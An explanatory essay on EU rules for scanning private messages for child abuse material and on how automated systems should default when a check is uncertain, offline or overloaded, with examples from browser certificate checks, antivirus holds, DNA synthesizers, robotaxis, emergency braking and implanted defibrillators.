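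Under the regulation, software that scans text must not be able to deduce the substance of a message. It may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse, and for grooming it must rely on risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. The employee who reviews a message, however, has to understand its substance. A conversation between a 15-year-old and an adult cousin has both risk factors, so an employee might read it even though the software isn't allowed to deduce what it is about.

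This restriction may also produce more false alarms. A language model that interprets whole conversations might recognise the aunt, but it's hard to see how it could do this without deducing the substance of what it reads. Simpler software would reveal less by itself but might send more innocent conversations to staff.

The regulation leaves national rules on professional secrecy intact, including those that protect patients' messages to their doctors. But a company may not know that a photo was meant for a doctor until a reviewer has opened it. If the reviewer finds no sign of abuse, the company must delete the data immediately, which prevents later misuse, but the reviewer has already seen the photo. In suspected cases, the company may normally keep the data for no more than 12 months.

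### How the interim law lapsed and returned

The Commission proposes EU laws, and usually both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, must approve them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the interim law by two years. The votes below come from Parliament's own accounts. *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* covers the 11 March vote, *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) covers the 26 March vote, and *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) covers the 9 July vote.

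| Date in 2026 | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Approve a narrower extension, until August 2027 | 458 | 103 | 63 |
| 26 March | Approve the Commission's proposal | 228 | 311 | 92 |
| 9 July | Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 17 |
| 9 July | Reject that text after Parliament's amendments | 276 | 286 | 30 |

Birgit Sippel, who led Parliament's work on the extension, wanted to limit scanning to known material and material someone had flagged, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*. The Council wanted to extend the law unchanged. Its talks with Parliament failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), and the law expired on 3 April.

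The Council then sent its own text to Parliament for a second reading. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it, more than voted to keep it. The rejection failed because at that stage it needed an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Members passed amendments that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

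Some published vote counts are wrong. Mondaq's *Chat Control* dates Parliament's first rejection to 20 March, with a count of 307 to 306, and gives the 26 March count as the result of the 9 July vote. According to Tech2Geek, the 307–306 vote was on an amendment to ban automated scanning of private communications.

The Council accepted Parliament's amendments on 22 July, according to the Official Journal, which dates the regulation 24 July. When it took effect on 31 July, scanning companies had gone nearly four months without an EU-wide exception.

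The new exception doesn't cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" exclude messages that the app hasn't encrypted yet, so a company can't use the exception to scan a message with a classifier on the phone just before encryption, even if staff would confirm every finding. The old law didn't expressly rule out scanning at that point.

### Three plans for a permanent law

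The Commission's 2022 proposal was much more forceful than the interim law. According to Mondaq, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative authority for a detection order requiring a service to scan for abuse material or grooming. The order could cover encrypted services and last up to 24 months for abuse material or 12 months for grooming. Companies and users could appeal. The proposal would also create an EU Centre to screen out clearly unfounded reports and pass the rest to the police. This screening could catch some mistakes that a company's reviewers missed, but it would also show some innocent people's pictures to another group of strangers.

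In November 2023 Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from these orders. It also wanted each order to have a time limit, require approval from a judicial authority, and be used only as a last resort. The Council spent years without reaching a position. In October 2025 Denmark, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed dropping mandatory orders and making the voluntary exception permanent.

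*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Council, which represents governments, wanted to let companies scan everyone, while Parliament wanted to make scanning mandatory but limit it to suspects. The latest positions are known partly from leaked papers. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026) summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, and heise online's *Chat scanning* describes a paper of 27 November by Ireland, which currently holds the Council presidency.

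| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2026 | Irish presidency, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom companies could scan | Users of a service under an order | Specific suspects | All users voluntarily, plus certain users or parts of a service under an order |
| Who would approve it | A court or independent authority | A judge | Nobody for voluntary scans; an authority for orders |
| What they could look for | Known material, new material and grooming | Known material | Known and new material under an order, with grooming left for later; governments disagree about voluntary scans |

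According to the cable, at least nine governments want voluntary scans to cover known material, new material and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known material.

The confirmation rule could matter less under Parliament's plan, because the interim law requires confirmation only for new material and grooming, and Parliament would not let companies search for either. It matters most under the Council's plan. If the Council simply made the interim exception permanent, the rule would presumably become permanent too. But the rule may not survive unchanged. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, from netzpolitik.org, reports a warning from the German lawyers' association (DAV) that the Irish proposal would weaken the law's protections in general.

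### Missed victims and delayed reports

Child-protection groups object to searching only for known material because this can miss children who are being abused now. An image enters a database only after someone has found and verified it, so the search misses new images, which may be the first sign that a child is in danger. Software that detects grooming might reveal an abuser before any picture exists. A coalition of child-rights advocates, which Eurochild quoted in December 2025, called for a permanent legal basis that covers known material, new material and grooming. France and Hungary also insisted on including grooming.

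These groups' evidence is less specific than their argument. Spain's representative said Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The organisations could presumably find the videos because they weren't in private messages, so the finding isn't evidence of what scanning private messages would add. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies abuse images, wrote that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. That supports searching for known images, which Parliament would accept for suspects, but not searching for new ones.

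The police worry about losing leads. When the interim law was about to lapse, Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* states that up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse start with companies' reports. If that is roughly right, losing the reports would do serious harm. But the figure doesn't separate known images from new ones, or private messages from public posts, so we can't use it to estimate how many investigations Parliament's narrower plan would prevent.

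Human confirmation also takes time. Suppose the software flags 10,000 new items a day and the staff can check 9,000. After 30 days, 30,000 items are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three days if the staff check them in order. They could check the most urgent cases first, but only if the software can identify them. The interim law sets no deadline for confirmation. Its duty to report "without delay" applies to verified suspicions, so it may do little to shorten the queue.

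### Errors and mass surveillance

Critics of scanning make two main objections, and human confirmation is a better answer to one than to the other.

In March, more than 800 scientists and researchers wrote to Parliament questioning the reliability of the proposed detection technologies. Human confirmation addresses much of this concern, except where the reviewer repeats the software's mistake.

They also argue that scanning everyone is wrong even if the software rarely makes mistakes. In April 2026 Germany's data protection authorities urged the EU to rule out mass surveillance of chats without suspicion, Kosmo reports. The DAV's president said that such surveillance doesn't become lawful just because it is voluntary for the company. Users have no such choice. Human confirmation can't resolve this objection, because the company scans everyone before any reviewer gets involved.

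The preamble to the interim law gives the critics some support by acknowledging that permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of all users' communications interferes with their right to confidentiality. A permanent exception could still be legal, because EU law allows some interference if it is necessary and proportionate. But the acknowledgement makes the law's temporary status part of its defence, and the Irish presidency would remove that part by extending the exception indefinitely.

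Approval by a judge would answer the surveillance objection much better and would reduce errors. On Microsoft's traffic, the phone check in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, would flag 41 innocent pictures for every illegal one. If a judge allowed searches only of people the police had good reason to suspect, and 1% of those people's pictures were illegal, the same software would flag about 91 illegal pictures for every innocent one. Staff would see far fewer innocent pictures, and everyone else's messages would stay private.

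The drawback is that the police need a suspect before they can ask a judge for a targeted search. If most investigations begin with a company's report, targeted searches will miss many offenders whom nobody has reported. Parliament's plan therefore depends on the police finding enough suspects in other ways, such as through victims, undercover work and reports from other users. The sides disagree largely about how many offenders the police would find this way, which the 80% figure doesn't show.

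Parliament's plan is also stricter than it would need to be if errors were the only concern. If targeting makes false alarms this rare, the police could search suspects' messages for new images too without overwhelming the reviewers. Sippel defended her similar limit on the interim law as a way to keep the law proportionate and help it withstand a court challenge, which is a better reason for the limit than the error rate.

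### Encrypted messages and the December talks

In June, negotiators for the Commission, Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law, according to anoni.net, which cites leaked documents. France later described this as a concession to Parliament. The sixth round of political talks, on 29 September, ended without agreement on scanning private chats, which remained the main obstacle, Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

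The agreement on encryption now looks less certain. Another leak, on 1 December, prompted the DAV to warn that Ireland wanted to drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The DAV fears that this would let companies scan messages on people's phones before encryption. The Council had left room for such a change. When it accepted Parliament's exclusion in July, it said this didn't determine its position on the permanent law, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

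Rudl (2026) wrote in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that by late November the Council was apparently considering a way around Parliament's negotiators. The presidency denied contacting the leaders of Parliament's political groups. National governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss what the Council should offer. The same day, more than 600 scientists from 34 countries warned against making voluntary scanning permanent.

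As of 2 December, the negotiators still planned to finish on 8 December, but netzpolitik.org described success as far from certain. If they fail, the interim law, including its confirmation rule and its exclusion of encrypted messages, will continue to apply until 3 April 2028.

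## What a device does when it is unsure or disconnected

If a server or a person has to approve an action before it happens, the device needs a rule for what to do while it waits and what to do if no answer arrives. When the system can't complete a check or the result is unclear, a system that fails open allows the action, and one that fails closed blocks it.

### When refusing is safe

The traditional advice is to refuse. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for secure design, meaning that software denies access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a programmer forgets to let an accountant open a file, the accountant complains and someone fixes it. But if the software admits everyone except people on a list, and the programmer leaves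 a name off, that person gets in and the mistake may go unnoticed.

Saltzer and Schroeder called refusal "a safe situation". Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, objects that this assumes a computer's job is to provide information. A user who can't open another file still has the files they had before. But software now also controls physical things, where refusal can do harm. He describes a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, that lost its internet connection when attackers flooded it with traffic. The heating shut down because the heaters kept rebooting in failed attempts to restore the connection, not because the attack itself turned it off. After a freezing week, someone had to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall.

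A bank vault that stays locked when its software fails protects the money, and customers can usually wait. But if an ambulance won't start because it can't verify the driver's badge, a patient may die. Some doors need both defaults. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which people inside can use in an emergency but people outside can't open.

Saltzer and Schroeder's own paper gives a reason not to refuse every time. It lists preventing an authorised person from using the system as one of three kinds of security violation. If a device refuses everyone when a check fails, attackers who can make the check fail can lock out authorised users. Massacci adds that a US government catalogue of security measures includes an instruction for organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, but no guidance on how to choose.

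### Unsure, disconnected or overloaded

Designers often write one rule for every case in which a device gets no clear answer. Three different events can cause this, and they call for different responses:

| Event | What it reveals about the item | Who could cause it on purpose | What may resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is near a threshold | The item is hard to classify | Whoever made the item | More information or a different kind of check |
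| The device has no connection | Usually nothing | The device's owner, or whoever controls the network | Time, or another check on the device |
| The reviewers are overloaded | Usually nothing | Anyone who can send many doubtful items | More reviewers or fewer requests |

Suppose a messaging app sends suspicious attachments to a server and opens them if it gets no reply. The designer may have been thinking of an attachment that the classifier scores at 0.6, which is probably worth the risk. But in flight mode, the app would also open one scored at 0.99. Payment terminals avoid this problem by recording each reason for going online separately, so their default action codes can treat each one differently.

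A phone should respond differently to an overloaded server than to a lost connection. Retrying every second is reasonable if the phone has just come out of a tunnel. But if the server is overloaded, 10,000 phones retrying every second will add 10,000 requests a second. The phones should instead wait longer after each failed attempt and randomize the wait so that they don't all retry at once.

### Choosing a default

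The cost comparison behind the score thresholds also works here, except that the device can't escalate and has to allow or block. If *M* is the harm of wrongly allowing something, *B* the harm of wrongly blocking it, and *q* the probability that an item is harmful, given that the event has occurred, the device should block when:

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

With invented costs, the rule gives very different thresholds:

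| System | Wrongly allowing (*M*) | Wrongly blocking (*B*) | Block if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank vault | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Television website | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Ambulance | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 95% |

The television example comes from the blog The Universe of Discourse. A company wanted to let cable subscribers watch HBO programmes on its website, but the system that held their login details could handle only a small fraction of the requests. The Universe of Discourse calls this a rare case in which a login check should fail open. Letting in a non-subscriber by mistake would give that person a free programme, while blocking would turn away paying customers.

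An adversary who can cause the event changes *q*. Suppose one connection in a million is an attack, and a security check fails by accident on 10% of connections. If attackers can't influence the check, *q* is still one in a million among the failures. If they can make it fail every time, *q* rises to about one in 100,000. That may still be low enough for the rule to correctly recommend failing open, because almost all the failures affect honest people. But the check no longer stops any attacker who knows how to make it fail, so the designer should look for one that attackers can't interrupt.

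For a photo scanner, "fail closed" could mean blocking the picture or blocking a report about its owner, so the designer has to apply the rule to each separately. Wrongly allowing a report means a false accusation, whereas holding it back usually means a delay. Neither a lost connection nor a tired reviewer is evidence of guilt, so neither should let the phone report someone by itself. (Some actions can't wait for an answer at all, and they need separate rules.)

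### Web browsers and revoked certificates

A website's certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. An organisation called a certificate authority issues it. Anyone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site, so the authority revokes the certificate before it expires. The browser then has to find out that the certificate has been revoked.

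For years, browsers asked the authority during the visit, mostly through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP):

1. The site sends its certificate to the browser.
2. The browser asks the authority whether it has revoked the certificate.
3. If the authority replies that it has, the browser rejects the certificate.
4. If no reply arrives, the browser either rejects the certificate ("hard fail") or accepts it ("soft fail").

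Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* favoured hard fail as far as possible, but browsers generally used soft fail. Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Chrome, explained why in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks the certificate authority's servers until a guest logs in, but the login page may have a certificate that the browser needs to check, so under hard fail the guest couldn't log in. An attacker could also take many websites offline at once by flooding one authority's servers. A comment in Mozilla's bug tracker says that network errors caused about 10% of OCSP checks to fail, so hard fail would have blocked many legitimate visits.

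Soft fail had a worse problem. To use a stolen key against someone, a thief has to intercept that person's traffic, for example with a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, and can then usually block the revocation check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker who could redirect only the website's traffic could instead attach an authority's reply from before the revocation, since such replies stay valid for days.

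Langley made an exception for signed programs that arrive by email. An attacker can email a program without controlling the recipient's network, but would need that control to block the check, so soft fail still makes the attack harder.

Online checks also revealed to certificate authorities which sites people visited. Aas (2025) reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at the service's peak. Let's Encrypt switched the service off in August 2025, mainly to protect privacy.

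Browsers can instead keep a list of revoked certificates on the device. Google sends Chrome users a short list, which contains about 35,000 of the four million revocations, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Desktop Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs. It updates the list every 12 hours, which takes about 300 kB a day. Because the lookup is local, a failed or blocked request during the visit doesn't defeat the check. As Langley pointed out about Chrome's list, an attacker would have to block every update from the moment the certificate was revoked. The browser still needs a default for when its list is out of date.

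### Microsoft Defender's ten-second hold

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, fails closed for a few seconds and then fails open. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, when Defender finds a suspicious program or script from the internet that it doesn't recognise, it sends the file's hash to Microsoft's cloud service. If the service can't decide from the hash, Defender locks the file and uploads a copy for further analysis. The service then tells Defender to allow or block the file.

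The lock lasts 10 seconds by default, and administrators can extend it to a maximum of 60. If no verdict arrives before the lock ends, Defender lets the file run.

The hold works because *B* depends on time. Waiting ten seconds for a program is a small annoyance, but waiting a day could stop someone from working. Suppose a company's computers lock 1,000 files a day, of which 20 are malicious, and the cloud answers 90% of queries within 10 seconds and 99% within 60. With the default 10-second hold, two malicious files a day would run without a verdict. With the longest hold, 60 seconds, about one would every five days. The longer hold would add at most 83 minutes of waiting a day across the whole company. That seems worth it for an office, and Microsoft's guide to evaluating Defender adds the full 50 seconds.

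These invented numbers are based on the assumption that malicious files get answers as quickly as harmless ones. An attacker who could make a file slow to analyse, or delay the reply, might get past any hold that lets the file run once time is up.

Microsoft's documentation describes settings on either side of this compromise. An asynchronous check lets a file open while the cloud is still analysing it. A setting called Zero Tolerance blocks all unknown programs. That could suit a cash register that runs the same three programs every day, but it would be very frustrating for a software developer, whose new programs would be blocked as unknown.

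### A DNA synthesizer that waits for permission

A benchtop DNA synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory from a sequence entered into its software. The manufacturer could program it to send each sequence to a service that screens for matches with dangerous pathogens, and not to start synthesis until the service clears the sequence.

Failing closed suits this machine much better than a browser. Most researchers can wait a day for a piece of DNA, but a wrongly approved sequence could contribute to an outbreak. If wrongly allowing a job does 100 million units of harm and wrongly delaying one does 100, the machine should refuse whenever the chance of misuse exceeds one in a million. Cutting the connection wouldn't help someone with bad intentions, because the machine would stop. They would have to alter its software instead, which is a real risk when the machine is in their own laboratory.

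Blocking would do more harm if the screening service failed for a week and every customer's machine stopped at once. A laboratory developing a test during an epidemic might face serious delays. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by using several independent screening services, so that one failure wouldn't stop the machines. A machine could also keep running by screening against a list stored on it, but anyone who extracted the list could privately check which sequences would pass.

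### From fingerprint to passcode

Phones already use the passcode as a stronger check than a fingerprint, and it needs no network. If the fingerprint reader doesn't recognise a finger, the phone lets the person try again. After several failures, it stops accepting fingerprints and asks for the passcode. It also asks for the passcode after a restart or when too much time has passed since someone last entered it.

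A thief can easily trigger the fallback from fingerprint to passcode by using the wrong finger, but gains nothing, because the passcode is normally harder to guess than the sensor is to fool. A mischievous child can usually do no worse than make the owner type six digits. The two checks also tend to fail for different reasons. Damp skin may cause the fingerprint reader to fail, but it doesn't affect the owner's memory of the passcode. The fallback is weaker if the thief has watched the owner enter the passcode.

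The number of attempts matters because a sensor can also accept a fake. Suppose a moulded copy of the owner's finger fools one phone's sensor 7% of the time and another's 20%. If each attempt is independent, five attempts would open the first phone about 30% of the time and the second about 67%. Android grades biometric sensors partly by how often testers fool them, and gives weaker sensors less authority. A designer could likewise set the authority of other on-device classifiers by how well they resist deliberate attacks, as well as by how accurately they classify ordinary inputs.

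The time limit eventually locks out a thief who doesn't have the passcode, even if the sensor accepts a fake every time.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

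*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, some of them blocking other Waymo taxis. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. A car may still be unable to move after staff approve it to do so.

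A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose 40 people each answer a request in 30 seconds, or 80 a minute in total. On a normal day the cars send 20 a minute and get an answer at once. If a blackout raises this to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes seven and a half minutes. Ten more people would have prevented the backlog, but only if they were already on duty when the blackout began.

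The cars may also have had trouble reaching the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention the networks, how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited. Its account therefore doesn't show how many cars stopped because they were unsure, how many because the staff were busy, and how many because they had no signal.

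Stopping is often a sensible default when a single self-driving car can't determine how to proceed on a quiet street. When hundreds stop at the same time, they can block the roads that fire engines and ambulances need. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, which kept them out of the way without requiring a decision about each junction.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The change lets the cars act without confirmation more often in the conditions that overloaded the staff. Whether this is wise depends on how often the staff had rejected a car's plan, which Waymo hasn't said. If they nearly always approved it, the requests added delay and little safety.

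An earthquake would be a harder test because it could knock out traffic lights as well as leave debris on the road. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle one properly, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A useful test would cut the connection and overload the staff at the same time.

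### Between allowing and blocking

A device can often postpone the choice between allowing and blocking. A phone that flags a photo while offline can queue the case until it reconnects. This works for a report about a stored picture, which can usually wait a day, but not for a car at a junction. Even then, the owner might delete the picture or stay offline indefinitely. Anyone who gets into the phone could also see from the queue which pictures the classifier had flagged, rightly or wrongly. And if a million phones reconnect after the same outage, they will create a backlog like Waymo's.

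Allowing an action only up to a cap limits the loss from mistakes. The Swedish card scheme does this with offline purchases. A messaging service could let a suspicious new account write to five people a day until someone reviews it. A spammer would reach very few people, while someone who had just changed phone numbers could still contact their family. The service would also need to limit how many accounts one person can open, or a spammer could avoid the cap by opening thousands.

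Quarantine blocks an item without punishing the person who has it. An email program could keep a suspicious attachment locked but deliver the rest of the message. The designer has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the attachment. Defender holds a file for at most a minute before releasing it, whereas a company's email system might keep the attachment locked until the recipient asks for it.

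A device's authority can also expire unless the device renews it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of systems that remember an earlier permission, because someone may have withdrawn it since. An expiry date limits how long a device can act on an outdated permission.

Website certificates are moving toward shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). A thief who steals the key to one can use it for less than a week, compared with up to 90 days for the standard certificate. ISRG, the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, says these certificates contain no addresses for online revocation checks, so there is no check for a thief to block. They are optional, but the CA/Browser Forum (2025), which sets the industry's rules, plans to reduce the maximum lifetime of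 all website certificates from 398 days to 47 by March 2029.

Certificates that expire fail closed after a delay, so websites that use them depend on the certificate authority staying in service. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates after discovering that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required field (*2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). According to mySites.guru (2026), websites renew six-day certificates about every two and a half days, and most renew 90-day certificates after 60 days. If an outage began just as a renewal was due, a site with a six-day certificate would have about four days before browsers rejected its certificate, and a site with a 90-day certificate would have a month.

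The designer of an offline device has to make the same choice. A DNA synthesizer that could run for two days on its last downloaded screening list would keep working through most network failures. If it could run for two months, a customer could disconnect it and use an outdated list the whole time.

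## When there is no time to ask

Some devices have to act on a classifier's output without asking first, because the harm would happen before an answer arrived. A car about to hit a pedestrian can't wait for someone to look at its camera images, whereas a DNA synthesizer can wait a day for permission. Many urgent decisions don't meet this condition because they still leave a minute or two for a check.

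### A time budget

A designer can test whether there is time to ask by comparing how long the device has to prevent the harm with how long an answer takes to arrive. The designer should use the time for a slow answer, not an average one. If one request in 100 takes two seconds, a car that always waited for a reply would wait two seconds in one emergency out of 100.

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres a second, so it covers 5.6 metres during a 200-millisecond round trip to a server. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 48 metres. A car that starts braking 48 metres from a stationary lorry therefore just avoids a crash, but if it first waits 200 milliseconds for the server, it hits the lorry at about 34 km/h. A human reviewer who needed 30 seconds would answer after the car had travelled more than 800 metres.

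The designer has to do this for each action separately. The car must brake at once, but a report that its driver was speeding could wait a week. So having no time to ask before braking does not justify letting the car file the report without asking.

US regulators want to require on-board brake control in cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the June proposal from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wouldn't let a manufacturer rely on a system that only sends braking commands from outside the car.

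### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and then applies the brakes. The current US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), requires the car to warn the driver with a sound and a red symbol, and then to brake by itself if a crash is imminent. The system must work between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian.

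In the tests for missed detections, the car must not touch the target. If the target is a stopped car and nobody presses the brake pedal, testers can choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h.

The rule also has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. Testers drive the car over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches, and then between two stationary cars about 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 9 km/h, so the limit allows light braking but not an emergency stop.

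These tests don't establish a false positive rate because they cover only two situations, both in daylight on a dry track. A car that passes both could still brake unnecessarily in other situations. Truck drivers have told regulators about systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

Cars already on the road provide more evidence. The Hyundai figures below come from Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA published the figures for the Honda Insight and Passport, and Quartz's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* gives the figures for the CR-V and Accord as of April 2024.

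| Cars | Number covered | Reports or complaints | Reported crashes | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–26 | 421,000 | 376 | 4 | 4 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 8 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | 112 |

These figures aren't false positive rates either, because many drivers never complain, some may complain about braking that was justified, and the cars had been on the road for different lengths of time. But a false alarm can injure people who never bought the system. In all four Hyundai crashes, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind.

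Hyundai said its camera software was "conservatively tuned to detect impending frontal crashes", according to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026). Hyundai seems to mean that the software brakes even when a crash is uncertain. In a system that reports people to the police, a conservative setting would instead mean acting less often. Neither braking nor doing nothing is always safe in a moving car, so the rule requires tests for both needless braking and failure to brake.

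A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the radar software in some Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks doesn't save its settings correctly. The software then reverts to a default that places the radar too far to the left, so the truck may brake for a vehicle in the next lane. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks but estimated that 0.1% of them, about six, had the fault.

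The rule bars manufacturers from giving ordinary drivers an off switch, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing and some off-road driving. The car must also check the system continuously and alert the driver if a blocked sensor or another fault has weakened it.

New cars have to comply from 1 September 2029. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an NHTSA press release of 24 November 2026, announces a proposal to move that date to September 2031. Despite the headline, the change is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA says that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It also asks for data on false braking, which could get worse if manufacturers make their systems brake more readily to pass the contact tests.

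The delay could itself lead to deaths. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, in The National Law Review, reports that when NHTSA adopted the rule in 2024, it estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The main carmakers' association has challenged the rule in court and says it will "endlessly" frustrate drivers. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which supports the rule, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Most new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the dispute is about how well it must work.

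### How long a defibrillator can wait

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device in a patient's chest that stops dangerously fast heart rhythms with a shock or with pacing, a burst of weaker, rapid pulses. The worst of these rhythms, ventricular fibrillation, stops the heart from pumping, and the patient may be unconscious within seconds, so there is no time to ask a cardiologist before the device acts.

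The usual trigger is a heart rate that stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time. Some less dangerous rhythms also meet that condition, and some dangerous ones would end without treatment. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* notes that an inappropriate shock is painful, can disturb the heart's rhythm and may increase the risk of death. It reports that 7% of patients receive one over four years with modern settings.

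MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, tested whether ICDs were acting too soon. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three device settings. All had an ICD as a precaution, not because they had already survived a dangerous rhythm.

| Group | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Wait before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 | 2.5 seconds |
| | 200 or more | 1 second |
| High-rate | 200 or more | 2.5 seconds |
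| Delayed | 170–199 | 60 seconds |
| | 200–249 | 12 seconds |
| | 250 or more | 2.5 seconds |

In *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, patients in the high-rate group had a first inappropriate treatment at about a fifth of the conventional group's rate (hazard ratio 0.21) and died at less than half its rate (0.45). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups. The delayed group's ratios were 0.24 for inappropriate treatment and 0.56 for death, but its lower death rate could have been chance, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.02.

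The reduction in inappropriate treatment is convincing, but the reason for the lower death rate is less clear. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results hypothesis-generating and raises the possibility that pacing, as well as shocks, does harm. A later analysis of the data by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, still describes the cause as incompletely evaluated. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial.

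Patients with the new settings also received fewer "appropriate" treatments, meaning those for rhythms an ICD is supposed to treat, and came to no more harm. The American College of Cardiology takes this as a sign that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. The conventional settings therefore allowed only a second or two before treatment, when many patients could safely have waited much longer. Designers should measure how much time there is before claiming there is no time to ask.

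Other research supports waiting. In the ADVANCE III trial, the standard setting required 18 of 24 heartbeat intervals to be fast, and the longer one required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the longer setting adds at least 3.6 seconds. Patients with it had fewer inappropriate shocks and fainted no more often. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* reports that in the earlier PREPARE study, slower detection and less aggressive settings reduced the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9%.

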